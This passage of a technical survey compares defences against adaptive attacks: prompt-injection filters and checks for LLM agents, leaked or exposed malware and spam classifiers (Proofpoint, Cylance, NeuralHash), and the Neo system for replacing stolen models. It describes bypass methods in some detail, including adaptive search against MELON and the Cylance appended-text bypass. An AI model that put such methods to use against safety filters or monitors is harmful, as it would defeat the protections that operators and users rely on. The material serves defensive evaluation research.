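| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

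PIGuard was the most robust defence, but the system completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Testing with only the fixed attack can also miss weaknesses completely. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model.

The contest results partly support the defences. In one challenge against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another challenge, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the success rate was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). At least one participant also eventually succeeded in each challenge, and one success is enough to defeat a defence if attackers can share what works.

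Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because planted text can't redirect such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They object that these systems suit only a limited set of tasks.

### Replies and re-tests in 2026

Some defenders have responded by moving the protection out of the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that used more than 20,000 attacks to try to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was an output filter written in ordinary code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are presumably an easy case for such a filter, because a program can search for an exact string but not for harmful advice in general.

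Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded in 2.6% of cases. The researchers caution that they used a weak model and a single attack template. Croce and colleagues advise that an adaptive attack should be stronger than a non-adaptive one, so the 2.6% figure probably reflects the template's weakness more than Progent's strength.

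Other researchers still hope to improve training and detection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over existing defences on a small model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive one 41.8%. It attributes part of the problem to adversarial training on examples that cover too few strategies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes combining detectors that work in unrelated ways, so that an attacker has to evade all of them. This is reasonable, but Nasr and colleagues had already got past combinations of filters, so the proposal needs to be tested against attacks designed for the particular combination.

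Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that older attacks, collected in a public contest, succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then built an attacker from teams of agents that search in parallel, share notes and see each other's best attempts. It succeeded even against models that had looked robust, and each target's resistance fell considerably when a more capable model ran the attack. They switched off Gemini's external protections and counted an attack as a success only if the model made one particular tool call, which was unrelated to the user's request and could be harmless. The test therefore measures whether a model follows planted instructions, and its success rates are not rates of harm for a deployed product.

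### Knowing the method and holding the weights

Croce and colleagues assumed the attacker knows the method and has the weights of the classifier and any second network. Their main results therefore don't separate the benefit of knowing the method from that of having the weights, though some individual tests come closer.

Both PGD tests of closed-loop control used the classifier's weights, but only the second also used knowledge of the defence method. Accuracy was 34.5% in the first test and 9.5% in the second, so an attacker with stolen weights would have gained much more by taking the defence into account than by ignoring it.

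The attacks on MELON show how much an attacker without the weights gains from knowing the method. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs lead to the same tool call. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search soon found text that had a different effect in each run, and success rose to 95%.

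The anti-adversary defence makes the classifier more confident in whatever answer it was already going to give. This defeats attacks that rely on confidence scores but leaves the answers unchanged. An attack that used only the final label, with 10,000 queries, reduced accuracy from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as for the static model. Adversarial examples computed with the static model's weights reduced it a little further, to 63.7%.

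Access to the weights can still help an attacker a good deal. On Mądry and colleagues' network, attacks computed with the weights succeeded more often than attacks from an independent copy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* allows defenders to keep the weights secret, but argues that a convincing test must give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

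A test in which the attacker lacks the model's weights needs direct queries to the model as well as adversarial examples made on a copy. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks, which use such a copy, usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The same limit applies to grey-box results that depend on transfer.

### Attacking every version again

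Nasr and colleagues tested Llama-3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, which is the same model with further training against prompt injections made from templates. The pair resembles a system before and after an update.

| Test on AgentDojo | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack succeeds | 35% | 5% |
| Search against this model succeeds | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to first success | 14 | 37 |

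The training removed six out of every seven successes for the fixed attack. It removed only four out of every hundred when new attacks were run on each model, although attackers needed more than twice as many queries. A company that tested the update only against a list of old attacks would have concluded that it had nearly solved the problem.

The same thing can happen at every stage of a continual defence. Each update trains the model to handle the listed attacks, so a high score on them shows that the model has retained that training. The next attacker starts from the updated model and looks for an attack that still works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to a test set, the data that researchers hold back from training. By that comparison, an attack's examples become training data once a defender trains on them, and the next version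 needs a new test.

Running an old attack method again on the updated model, as Dai and colleagues did, is more informative than replaying stored examples from the earlier attack. It still doesn't test the defence against an attacker who invents a new method or adapts an old one to a change in the defence.

The list of old attacks remains useful for detecting forgetting, and the search for new attacks can also start from it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines attacks separately for each defence over at most ten rounds of queries, and carries nothing over from one defence to the next. That keeps a comparison between unrelated defences fair. But someone who has been attacking the same service for months would remember what worked, so a test of successive versions should let the attacker start from the attacks that succeeded against the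 previous version.

The effort needed to re-test a defence depends on who does the attacking. Nasr and colleagues' search needed at most 64,000 queries (80 × 800) for each defended model, and a defender could run it automatically after every update. Contests with hundreds of people take much longer, but on the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants together succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. A defender who updates every few hours could perhaps run the search each time and bring in human attackers whenever the defence mechanism changes. They would also have to repeat the search on versions that haven't changed, since Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that the same model becomes easier to attack as attackers get better models.

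## Deployed filters whose scores or models were exposed

Researchers who test a defence can decide what the attacker knows, but a company that sells a filter has less control because attackers can learn about it from its output, patents and talks, or the product itself. Researchers used such sources to learn about Proofpoint's email filter, Cylance's malware detector and NeuralHash, a network that Apple built to recognise known illegal images.

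### Proofpoint: scores in email headers

In 2019, Proofpoint's filter wrote a set of scores for each incoming email into the header, the technical information that travels with an email. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provides code that uses such scores to train a copy of the scoring model.

An outsider could obtain the scores by emailing an address that didn't exist. The filter scored the email and passed it on, and the customer's mail server returned it to the sender with the scores still in the header. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) points out that customers can prevent this with a setting that blocks email to invalid addresses before it reaches the mail server.

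MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps Pearce and Landers took to attack Proofpoint's email filter. They sent many emails through the filter and recorded one of its scores, which generally ran from 1 to 999 and was higher for safer emails. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in each email, ignoring word order. Then they searched this substitute model for words that raised or lowered the score, and used what they found to write malicious emails that scored well on the real filter. The attack relied on transfer from the substitute to the real filter, so it didn't require Proofpoint's weights.

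NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) is the entry for the flaw in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, for several reasons. The copied score was an intermediate one that the product doesn't use directly to block spam. Most customers had a newer engine, which updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient. The company also changed its spam rules every five minutes.

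MITRE describes the well-scored emails as having bypassed the filter, but the attack did not prove this, because the scores were intermediate and other checks could still have stopped the emails.

The frequent rule changes are less reassuring, because they make a copy less accurate only if they affect the words the attacker relies on, and an attacker who still receives scores can train a new copy. Withholding the scores is a more lasting remedy. Proofpoint recommended the setting for invalid addresses and offered removing the scores from headers as an option, but each customer had to make these changes.

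According to a more recent document (Proofpoint, 2026), the company keeps the training method for its detection models secret, retrains them on mistakes that its analysts have confirmed, and runs each new model alongside the old one on live traffic before switching over. It also keeps old versions in case it needs to go back to one, but going back would make any copy that an attacker had made of that version accurate again.

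### Cylance: a model inside the product

Cylance's customers installed its malware detector, including the model, on their own computers. The security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product and published its findings on 18 July 2019.

According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the researchers first turned on detailed logging, which showed each file's score, from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). They then found the model file. Cylance had encrypted it, but the product needs to decrypt the model to use it, so the key was in the product too. The researchers didn't need the key at first, because they wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring function and let them test as many files as they liked on their own machine.

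The detector describes each file with 7,000 numbers, called features. Three tables of weights convert these to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and then to a single score. The tables contain about 1.9 million weights in all (7,000 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256).

Many features depended on which pieces of text a file contained, and these were easy to manipulate because adding text to the end of a program doesn't change what it does. To find text that would make the model more likely to rate a file as harmless, the researchers looked at a short list of exceptions that could override the model's decision. One entry was for a popular game. They guessed that Cylance had later retrained the main model to accept the game, leaving it biased towards the game's text. When they added that text to a known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to +999. If their guess was right, retraining the model to fix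 its mistake about the game had introduced this weakness.

The researchers' own account is more convincing than MITRE's explanation that the exceptions overrode the main model. They considered disguising malware as one of the listed programs, but rejected the idea because they would have had to match thousands of features. They used the list only to choose which text to try.

The method worked on all ten programs in a list of the most common malware for May 2019. In a larger sample of 384 malicious files, the detector marked 88.54% as harmless after the researchers added the text several times. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in internal tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). At either rate, an attacker could easily find a file that worked.

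BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and announced three changes. It added checks for tampering to the code that extracts the features, strengthened the model to detect when certain features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company corrected the scoring on its own servers before sending the new version to customers' computers. The patch is dated 21 July, three days after the disclosure.

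The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text from working and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It based this judgment on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

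The patch also didn't reach every product at once. On 7 September, seven weeks after the disclosure, Skylight Cyber reported that the original bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers it had fixed the business edition, but they could not check this.

Cylance asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to test its fix. The testers altered common malware with the researchers' techniques and some additional ones. BlackBerry Cylance's announcement, *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), reports that the updated business edition caught every variation. This is better evidence than a test on the old files alone. But the announcement doesn't state how many files were tested or whether the testers studied the new model before choosing their alterations. If they didn't, the result is weak evidence of how the product would perform against an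 attacker who takes it apart.

### NeuralHash: weights extracted before launch

In 2021, Apple planned to check photographs on customers' devices against known images of child sexual abuse. Its NeuralHash algorithm would use a neural network to turn each photograph into a short code, called a hash, which the system would compare with the hashes of the known images. The hash was designed to stay the same when an image is resized or compressed, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes.

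Attackers could try to defeat such a system by altering an illegal image until its code changed, or by creating a harmless image with the same code as an illegal one, which is called a collision. With enough collisions, they could overwhelm Apple's reviewers or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

Apple had already shipped the network in iOS 14.3. Someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it there under disguised names and rebuilt the algorithm in Python. In the announcement, which iHorseHead reposted in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, Ygvar declined to distribute the network but said it was very easy to export. Ygvar's instructions also covered the then-current versions of macOS and iOS, according to a news report quoted by OSnews.

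Cory Cornelius soon used this work to produce two different images with the same code. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) predicted that harmless images matching prohibited ones would come next, and criticised Apple for considering the cryptography but not how attackers would approach the whole system. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argues that the collision was unsurprising and changed little.

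According to Roboflow's *NeuralHash Collisions*, Apple replied that a second, independent network on its servers would check every match before a person reviewed it. Attackers couldn't extract that network from a phone, so they would have to create a collision on NeuralHash and hope that it also fooled the second network. But because the second network would check only matches, it wouldn't catch an illegal image that someone had altered to avoid a match.

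*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* describes attacks that work without the model's weights, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented them. The attacks avoid detection, create near-collisions and reveal information about the original images. They work because NeuralHash is approximately linear. In a linear model, each pixel's effect on the output is the same whatever the rest of the image contains, so an attacker who learns these effects from some images can use them on others. The paper proposes a simple fix based on standard cryptography.

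Apple abandoned the plan before the system went into use, so it never had to update NeuralHash under attack. An update would have meant sending out a new network that produced different codes, so whoever held the illegal images would have had to reprocess the whole collection.

### Filters with published weights

Some developers of language-model filters publish the weights deliberately. Meta did so with PromptGuard, and OpenAI did so in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges text against a policy written by the operator. OpenAI said this design lets developers apply their own rules and revise them without retraining the model. With published weights, operators can also run the filter on their own servers instead of sending users' messages to another company. Outside researchers can examine the filter for weaknesses, but so can attackers, who can test any number of prompts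 in private before sending one to a real service.

The prompt-injection tests by Nasr and colleagues allow a rough comparison between published and private filters. PromptGuard, Protect AI's filter and PIGuard all have public weights, while Google offers Model Armor only as a service. Against the adaptive search, Model Armor did no better than Protect AI's filter and worse than PIGuard, so keeping its weights private gave it no clear advantage.

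This comparison doesn't measure how much public weights help an attacker, because the search only rewrote prompts and retried them, without computing gradients on any of the filters. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 test on an image classifier measures this more directly. Attacks using the real weights lowered accuracy by about 14 points more than attacks using an independent copy.

An operator can get private weights by training a public filter further on its own data. The attacker has only the old version, though prompts that fool it may still work on the new one if the training changed the filter only slightly.

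### How long an exposure lasts

Kaspersky's malware detector was partly exposed because it extracted features from files on the customer's computer before sending them to a classifier on Kaspersky's servers. MITRE describes how researchers reverse-engineered the extraction code, used the product to label a collection of files and trained a substitute classifier on the results. Most of the malware they altered to fool the substitute also got past the real detector. Keeping the weights on a server meant the researchers needed a substitute, but it didn't prevent the attack.

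The next table compares what an attacker could obtain in each case and how an update affects it.

| Filter | What the attacker could obtain | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | Scores, and a copy trained on them | The copy becomes less accurate until the attacker collects new scores |
| Kaspersky | Feature code, and a substitute trained on the detector's answers | The attacker has to label files and train again, but can reuse what they know about any unchanged features |
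| Cylance | Feature code, weights and scores | The attacker can extract the new model from the updated product |
| NeuralHash | Weights | The attacker could extract the new network from an updated device |
| Published language-model filter | Weights | The attacker can download the new version if the developer publishes it |

How much an update helps depends partly on how quickly the attacker can catch up. Suppose a company updates its filter every u days and an attacker needs e days to study each new version. If e is smaller than u, the attacker has up-to-date knowledge for this share of the time:

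$$\frac{u-e}{u}$$

If the defender updates the filter every 30 days and an attacker needs three days to catch up with each update, the attacker's knowledge is current 90% of the time. If the defender updates it daily, the same attacker never catches up, although old knowledge may still be enough if each update changes little.

A company that exposes only its filter's scores can slow an attacker by limiting queries, or it can hide the scores. It has fewer options once the model is on customers' devices. Encryption and disguised names slow down the first extraction, but later ones should be faster because the attacker can reuse the same tools. The attacker can also compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and use the old weakness against customers who haven't received the update.

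If a company runs the whole model on a server, it doesn't hand every new version to attackers, and it can replace the model for all customers at once. But if someone breaks into the server and steals the weights, the company needs a replacement that doesn't make the same mistakes as the stolen model.

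## Replacing a leaked model: the Neo recovery system (2022)

Shan and colleagues designed a system called Neo to replace leaked models. They assume that an intruder has copied the model from the server and that the owner has noticed. The owner must then restore the service with a model that resists attacks computed on the stolen one, without collecting new training data, which can take years.

With Neo, the owner trains a new version of the model from scratch after each breach, using the old data and some additional images. A filter then compares how the new version and all the leaked versions respond to each input, and rejects inputs that fit a leaked version suspiciously well.

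### Counting breaches

A persistent attacker may return and steal the replacement too. After several breaches, the attacker holds the weights of every leaked version and the filters that ran beside them. Shan and colleagues also give the attacker 10% of the original training data. The attacker can send only a limited number of queries to the current version, which returns only labels. All the attacks are targeted, so they succeed only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wants.

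The number of breaches recoverable (NBR) is how many breaches the owner can recover from before the success rate of attacks built on the leaked versions exceeds a limit the owner chooses. Shan and colleagues set this limit at 20%. If attacks succeed 4% of the time after one breach, 11% after two, 18% after three and 26% after four, the NBR is 3. The published values have decimals because they are averages over repeated runs.

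Shan and colleagues give two reasons for choosing 20%. The first is that models misclassify close to 20% of ordinary inputs on many tasks, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their ImageNet model does get 21.5% wrong, but their CIFAR-10 model gets only 7.9% wrong and their face recognition model 0.5%. The second reason is that an attacker would need at least five attempts on average. But if attempts succeed independently 20% of the time, an attacker who makes ten has an 89% chance of at least one success. The limit therefore suits a service that blocks users after a few suspicious inputs better than one that anyone can query anonymously.

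### Why a retrained model isn't enough

On average, the attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time against the leaked versions and 86.6% against the next version with the filter switched off. Even retraining the model with different additional images therefore stopped only about one successful attack in nine.

In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) considered simpler ways to vary a model. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Neo. An owner could change the random starting weights or the order of the training images, but the resulting models tend to be very similar. Changing the architecture may help, but there are a limited number of good architectures for a difficult task, and models with different architectures can still make the same mistakes.

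To bring an 86.6% success rate down to 20%, a filter has to catch about 77% of the attacks that fool the new version. The filter therefore provides most of Neo's protection, and the additional training images mainly make the filtering possible.

### Hidden training data

For each class, the owner adds images that have nothing to do with the task and labels them as that class. One version of a CIFAR-10 classifier might learn that stop signs are cats, and the next that some other traffic sign is a cat. Both versions still recognize real cats, because users don't send traffic signs to this classifier, but their responses differ slightly on unusual inputs such as adversarial examples. Shan and colleagues call the added images hidden distributions. Training minimizes

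$$\sum_{(x,y)\in \text{task}}\ell\big(F(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{c}\ \sum_{x\in \text{hidden}_c}\ell\big(F(x),c\big)$$

where F is the new version, ℓ is the loss, hidden_c is the set of images added to class c, and λ sets how much they count. Each class needs its own kind of hidden image, since training can become unstable if the same kind appears under several labels.

In the experiments, the hidden images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a list of 512 random numbers into a realistic image of a face. Similar lists give similar faces. For each class, the owner picks a random list and generates images from lists close to it. Shan and colleagues estimate that there are at least 2⁵¹² possible choices, far too many for an attacker to try.

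A network could learn one set of internal features for the real images and another for the hidden ones. An attacker could then target only the features of the real images, which all the versions share. To prevent this, Neo adds a training loss term that pushes the network to represent both kinds of image similarly.

Across 100 versions for each of four tasks, the hidden images reduced average accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than one percentage point compared with a standard model.

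### How the filter decides

An attacker who optimizes an image on a leaked version fits it to that version's particular boundaries. The image may also fool the new version, but usually less convincingly. Neo measures the difference with the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that a version gives to a label. The filter takes the label y that the current version G gives to input x, and finds the largest gap between G's loss and that of any leaked version F₁, …, F_i:

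$$\Delta_{\max}(x)=\max_{j}\Big[\ell\big(G(x),y\big)-\ell\big(F_j(x),y\big)\Big]=\max_j\ \ln\frac{p_j}{p_G}$$

It rejects the input if this gap reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the owner calculates the gap for ordinary images and chooses the value that only 5% of them exceed, or a different percentage if the service can tolerate more or fewer false positives. The owner repeats this after every breach.

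In the following example, versions 1 and 2 have leaked, version 3 is in service, and the threshold is 0.5. All the numbers are invented. Each cell gives the probability of "dog", with the loss in brackets. Version 3 classifies all three images as "dog".

| Image | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Largest gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | 0.94 (0.06) | 0.85 (0.16) | 0.91 (0.09) | 0.03 | Accept |
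| Attacked photograph of a cat | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.45 (0.80) | 0.79 | Reject |
| Another attacked cat | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.70 (0.36) | 0.31 | Accept |

For the first attacked cat, the gap is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 with version 1 and 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77 with version 2. The larger gap exceeds 0.5, so the filter rejects the image. The filter accepts the second attacked cat because version 3 is nearly as confident in the wrong answer as the leaked versions are.

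A leaked version can't give a label a probability above 1, so the gap is never larger than the current version's loss. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter accepts any attack that makes the current version more than 61% confident in the wrong label, so it can only catch attacks that transfer weakly.

The filter also accepts an attacked cat image that version 3 still labels "cat", since the label is correct and the gap is negative. The owner can still recognize these failed attacks because the old and new versions disagree about the label. This could help the owner find and block an attacker who tries repeatedly.

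### What the theorem covers

Shan and colleagues prove that the gap exists in a much simpler case. They treat the leaked model F and the new model G as straight lines near the attacked input, with the same slope but different intercepts. Let D be the difference between the intercepts, with G's the higher one, and let the loss be the squared distance from the attacker's target value. The attacker optimizes the input on F until only a small error e remains, with e² at most γ. On G the error is e − D, so the new model's loss is larger by

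$$(e-D)^2-e^2=D\,(D-2e)\ \ge\ D\,(D-2\sqrt\gamma)$$

This is always positive if D is more than twice √γ. If e is equally likely to lie anywhere between −√γ and √γ, the difference exceeds

$$T=D\,\big(D+2\sqrt\gamma-4\sqrt\gamma\,p\big)$$

with probability p. For example, with √γ = 0.1 and D = 0.4, the difference is always at least 0.08, and it exceeds 0.088 with 95% probability. The more the two versions differ, the easier it is to recognize an attack computed on the old one.

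The theorem also includes the claim that no attack transfers if D is greater than √γ′ − √γ, where γ′ is the largest loss at which G still gives the attacker's answer. This seems to be a mistake. If √γ = 0.1 and √γ′ = 0.5, the condition is D > 0.4. A D of 0.45 meets it, but if the attacker hits the target on F exactly, the loss on G is 0.45² ≈ 0.20, which is below the limit of 0.25, so the attack transfers. Only a D above √γ′ + √γ, which is 0.6 here, would rule out every attack. The lower limit on the gap doesn't depend on this claim.

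The theorem assumes that the models are straight lines with equal slopes and that the loss is squared, but Neo protects neural networks and its filter uses −ln p. The theorem also covers only an attacker who has one leaked version. It explains why the filter might work, but experiments are needed to show how well it works on real networks, especially after several breaches.

### From one breach to ten

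Shan and colleagues tested Neo on four image tasks against three attacks (PGD, CW and EAD). After one breach, Neo's filter caught at least 99.3% of the attacks on every task at a 5% false positive rate, and at least 98.9% at a 1% rate.

An attacker with several leaked versions can optimize an image on all of them at once, so that it fits no single version too closely. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the gap fell from 1.62 with one leaked version to 0.60 with seven. This means that a leaked version gave the attacker's label about five times the probability that the new version did after one leak, but only 1.8 times after seven. The gap for ordinary images had stayed below 0.5 after one breach, so attacks had become hard to tell from ordinary images. With seven leaked versions, the filter caught 81% of attacks, so at most 19% could have succeeded, just under the limit.

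The next table gives the NBR with 5% false positives. The last column shows the highest value that any alternative system reached against any of the three attacks.

| Task | PGD | CW | EAD | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Skin cancer (7 types) | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Face recognition (1,283 people) | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

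The paper gives the CIFAR-10 result for CW as 9.1 in one place and 9.7 in another.

Neo did better against CW and EAD, which Shan and colleagues consider stronger than PGD. Its NBR also rose when they gave PGD a larger budget. A stronger attack fits the leaked versions more closely, which makes it easier to detect. Testing Neo with the strongest standard attack therefore doesn't show its worst-case performance.

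At a 5% false positive rate, the service refuses one ordinary input in 20. Neo's CIFAR-10 versions classify 91.4% of ordinary images correctly, but with the filter running, the share that get a correct answer could be as low as 86%. With no false positives, the NBR under PGD was only a little over four on the worst task.

The filter also slows the service because each input has to pass through every leaked version. After seven breaches, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 35 milliseconds instead of 5, and an ImageNet image took 91 instead of 13. Running the versions in parallel on several processors shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

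### Models trained not to share mistakes

The obvious alternative is to train a group of models so that an adversarial example built against one rarely fools the others. Researchers designed such ensembles to run all their models together, so a single breach would expose all of them. Shan and colleagues therefore deployed the models one at a time and replaced each after a breach.

One of these methods, TRS, makes each model's response smoother and trains the models to have dissimilar gradients, so that a change that harms one doesn't harm another. Another, by Abdelnabi and Fritz, trains each model on FGSM examples computed on the others. Shan and colleagues also tried a variant of the second method with different architectures for different versions.

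They also adapted a trapdoor defence, which plants a different weakness in each version so that attacks on that version share a recognizable pattern. An attacker with several versions can avoid these patterns by looking for weaknesses the versions have in common. None of these systems reached an NBR of 2.

The comparison somewhat favours Neo, because TRS and the method of Abdelnabi and Fritz only reduce transfer, while Neo also has a filter. Without the filter, Neo's versions would typically fail after the first breach, because attacks transfer between them at an average rate of 86.6%. The experiments don't show how well a group of dissimilar models would do with Neo's filter added.

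However, the owner of an ensemble has to decide in advance how many models to train, and training them together is slow. Ding and colleagues found that training eight TRS models took more than 100 minutes per pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, while eight ordinary models would take under five minutes. For the skin cancer and face recognition tasks, a single pass took more than 16 hours. Ding and colleagues also cite a 79% transfer rate between the members of a five-model ensemble trained with DVERGE, a similar method.

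### Attacks designed against Neo

Shan and colleagues designed seven adaptive attacks for an attacker who has everything on the breached server and knows how Neo works, including which GAN it uses. An image that fits the leaked versions closely is easy to catch, and loosening the fit may leave it unable to fool the new version.

Some of the attacks try to avoid fitting the leaked versions too closely. In one, the attacker randomly changes the image at each step of the search, for instance by resizing it or blanking out some pixels, which lowered the NBR by at most 1.0. In another, the attacker stops the search before the leaked versions give the wrong answer with full confidence, which lowered the NBR by at most 0.8.

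A more precise attack backs away from the best solution by exactly the filter's threshold, which the attacker is assumed to have found through queries. Fewer than 36% of these images fooled the new version, and 37% of those also got past the filter, so at most about 13% of attempts succeeded. In principle, an attacker who knew in which direction the new version differed could offset the difference completely. That direction is hard to guess because an image has thousands of dimensions, whereas a straight line has only two directions.

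In the more damaging attacks, the attacker first alters the leaked versions and then fits the adversarial examples to the altered copies. Zeroing up to 30% of the weights and retraining the network on the stolen data reduced the NBR under PGD to about 5.5. Zeroing more weights made the copies so different that the attacks stopped transferring. In another attack, training substitutes on the leaked versions' outputs reduced the NBR by up to 1.6.

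The NBR fell most when the attacker tried to undo the hidden training. The attacker made each leaked version forget all the images the GAN can produce, then trained it on new hidden images of the attacker's choosing. This lowered the NBR under PGD by 1.7 on CIFAR-10, to 5.4, but raised it by 0.8 on the skin cancer task, because the forgetting damaged the network and its adversarial examples no longer transferred well.

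A loss of 1.7 is modest, but Neo's designers devised these attacks themselves, and the designers of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had missed serious weaknesses in similar tests. Shan and colleagues expect that someone could design a stronger attack on Neo. They report no attack that combines the two approaches, for instance by making random changes while attacking altered copies.

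They also do not test an attacker who starts with an adversarial example made on the leaked versions and improves it by querying the current one. A good starting point could greatly reduce the number of queries needed, and Ding and colleagues list limited query access among the known ways to make attacks transfer better.

### What has to stay secret

Neo satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well. In the tests, the attacker knows the method, the GAN, the leaked weights and the old filters. The owner has to protect the current weights, the hidden images and most of the training data.

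The owner can easily replace the hidden images by choosing new ones for each version, but the training data are harder to replace. With all of the data, an attacker could train any number of versions by Neo's own method without breaking into anything. Adversarial examples computed on those versions wouldn't fit the leaked ones especially closely, so the filter would have little to detect. Shan and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the attacker to 10% of the data and having the owner move the rest to an offline server after each recovery. Anyone can download CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the results for these datasets apply only if we imagine the data are private. The attacker also must not be able to get a very similar model elsewhere.

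Ding and colleagues recommend training several spare versions in advance, so that the owner can replace a stolen model immediately instead of leaving it in service or shutting the service down. The spares need protection too, because an intruder can take every version at once if they are on the same server as the current one.

### Breaches that nobody notices

Recovery begins only once the owner discovers the breach. Until then, the attacker has the weights of the version in service, and Neo provides almost no protection. The filter detects inputs that fit an older version better than the current one, but an adversarial example computed on the current version will usually fit that version best. The gap is then negative, and the filter accepts the input.

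Ding and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume owners detect breaches, because security software can record who opens which files, and investigators can trace harmful errors back to a compromised model. But tracing works only after the errors have happened, and a careful attacker may cause too few to prompt an investigation.

An owner could replace the model on a fixed schedule and treat every retired version as leaked. An unnoticed theft would then be useful only until the next replacement. But every retired version makes the filter slower. More seriously, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge, the filter needs all the earlier versions, so they all have to be on the server. After six replacements, someone who breaks in for the first time gets seven versions at once, which on CIFAR-10 is about as many as Neo can withstand. NBR therefore counts breaches of the service by any attacker,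 not how often one attacker has to break in.

Shan and colleagues considered a filter that doesn't need the old versions. It would search the area around each input for the lowest loss and use this to estimate how closely the input might fit a leaked version. They rejected it because the search takes several gradient calculations per input and relies on the lowest loss being similar for all versions, which may not be true.

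### Choosing better versions

Neo picks its hidden images at random, whereas Ding and colleagues choose them so that fewer attacks transfer between versions. In a simple case with two classes, linear classifiers and two-dimensional inputs, a well-chosen hidden point can tilt the second version's boundary so that no attack on the first version works on the second. Two random points have a 50% chance of tilting both boundaries the same way. As the owner adds versions, some overlap becomes unavoidable. In one worked example, their upper limit on the share of attacks that transfer rises to about 40% for eight versions.

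For neural networks, Neo uses trial and error instead of this geometry. The owner trains 50 candidate versions, each with hidden images altered to match a different point in the original network's internal features. After a breach, the owner attacks every unused candidate with examples computed on all the leaked versions and deploys the one that resists best. On CIFAR-10, an attack computed on one deployed version succeeded against another 19% of the time on average. But an attacker who combined seven leaked versions succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding Neo's filter reduced this to 22.5%.

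That last figure raises a doubt about Neo's results. Neo's NBR of 7.1 on CIFAR-10 under PGD means that, on average, attacks still succeeded at most 20% of the time after seven breaches. When Ding and colleagues, who include some of Neo's designers, re-tested it, attacks on the better-chosen versions succeeded slightly more than 20% of the time after seven breaches. Attacks on Neo's randomly chosen versions succeeded even more often, despite the filter. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the set-ups differ, for instance in how the hidden images are made. But an NBR of seven seems to depend on the details of the test.

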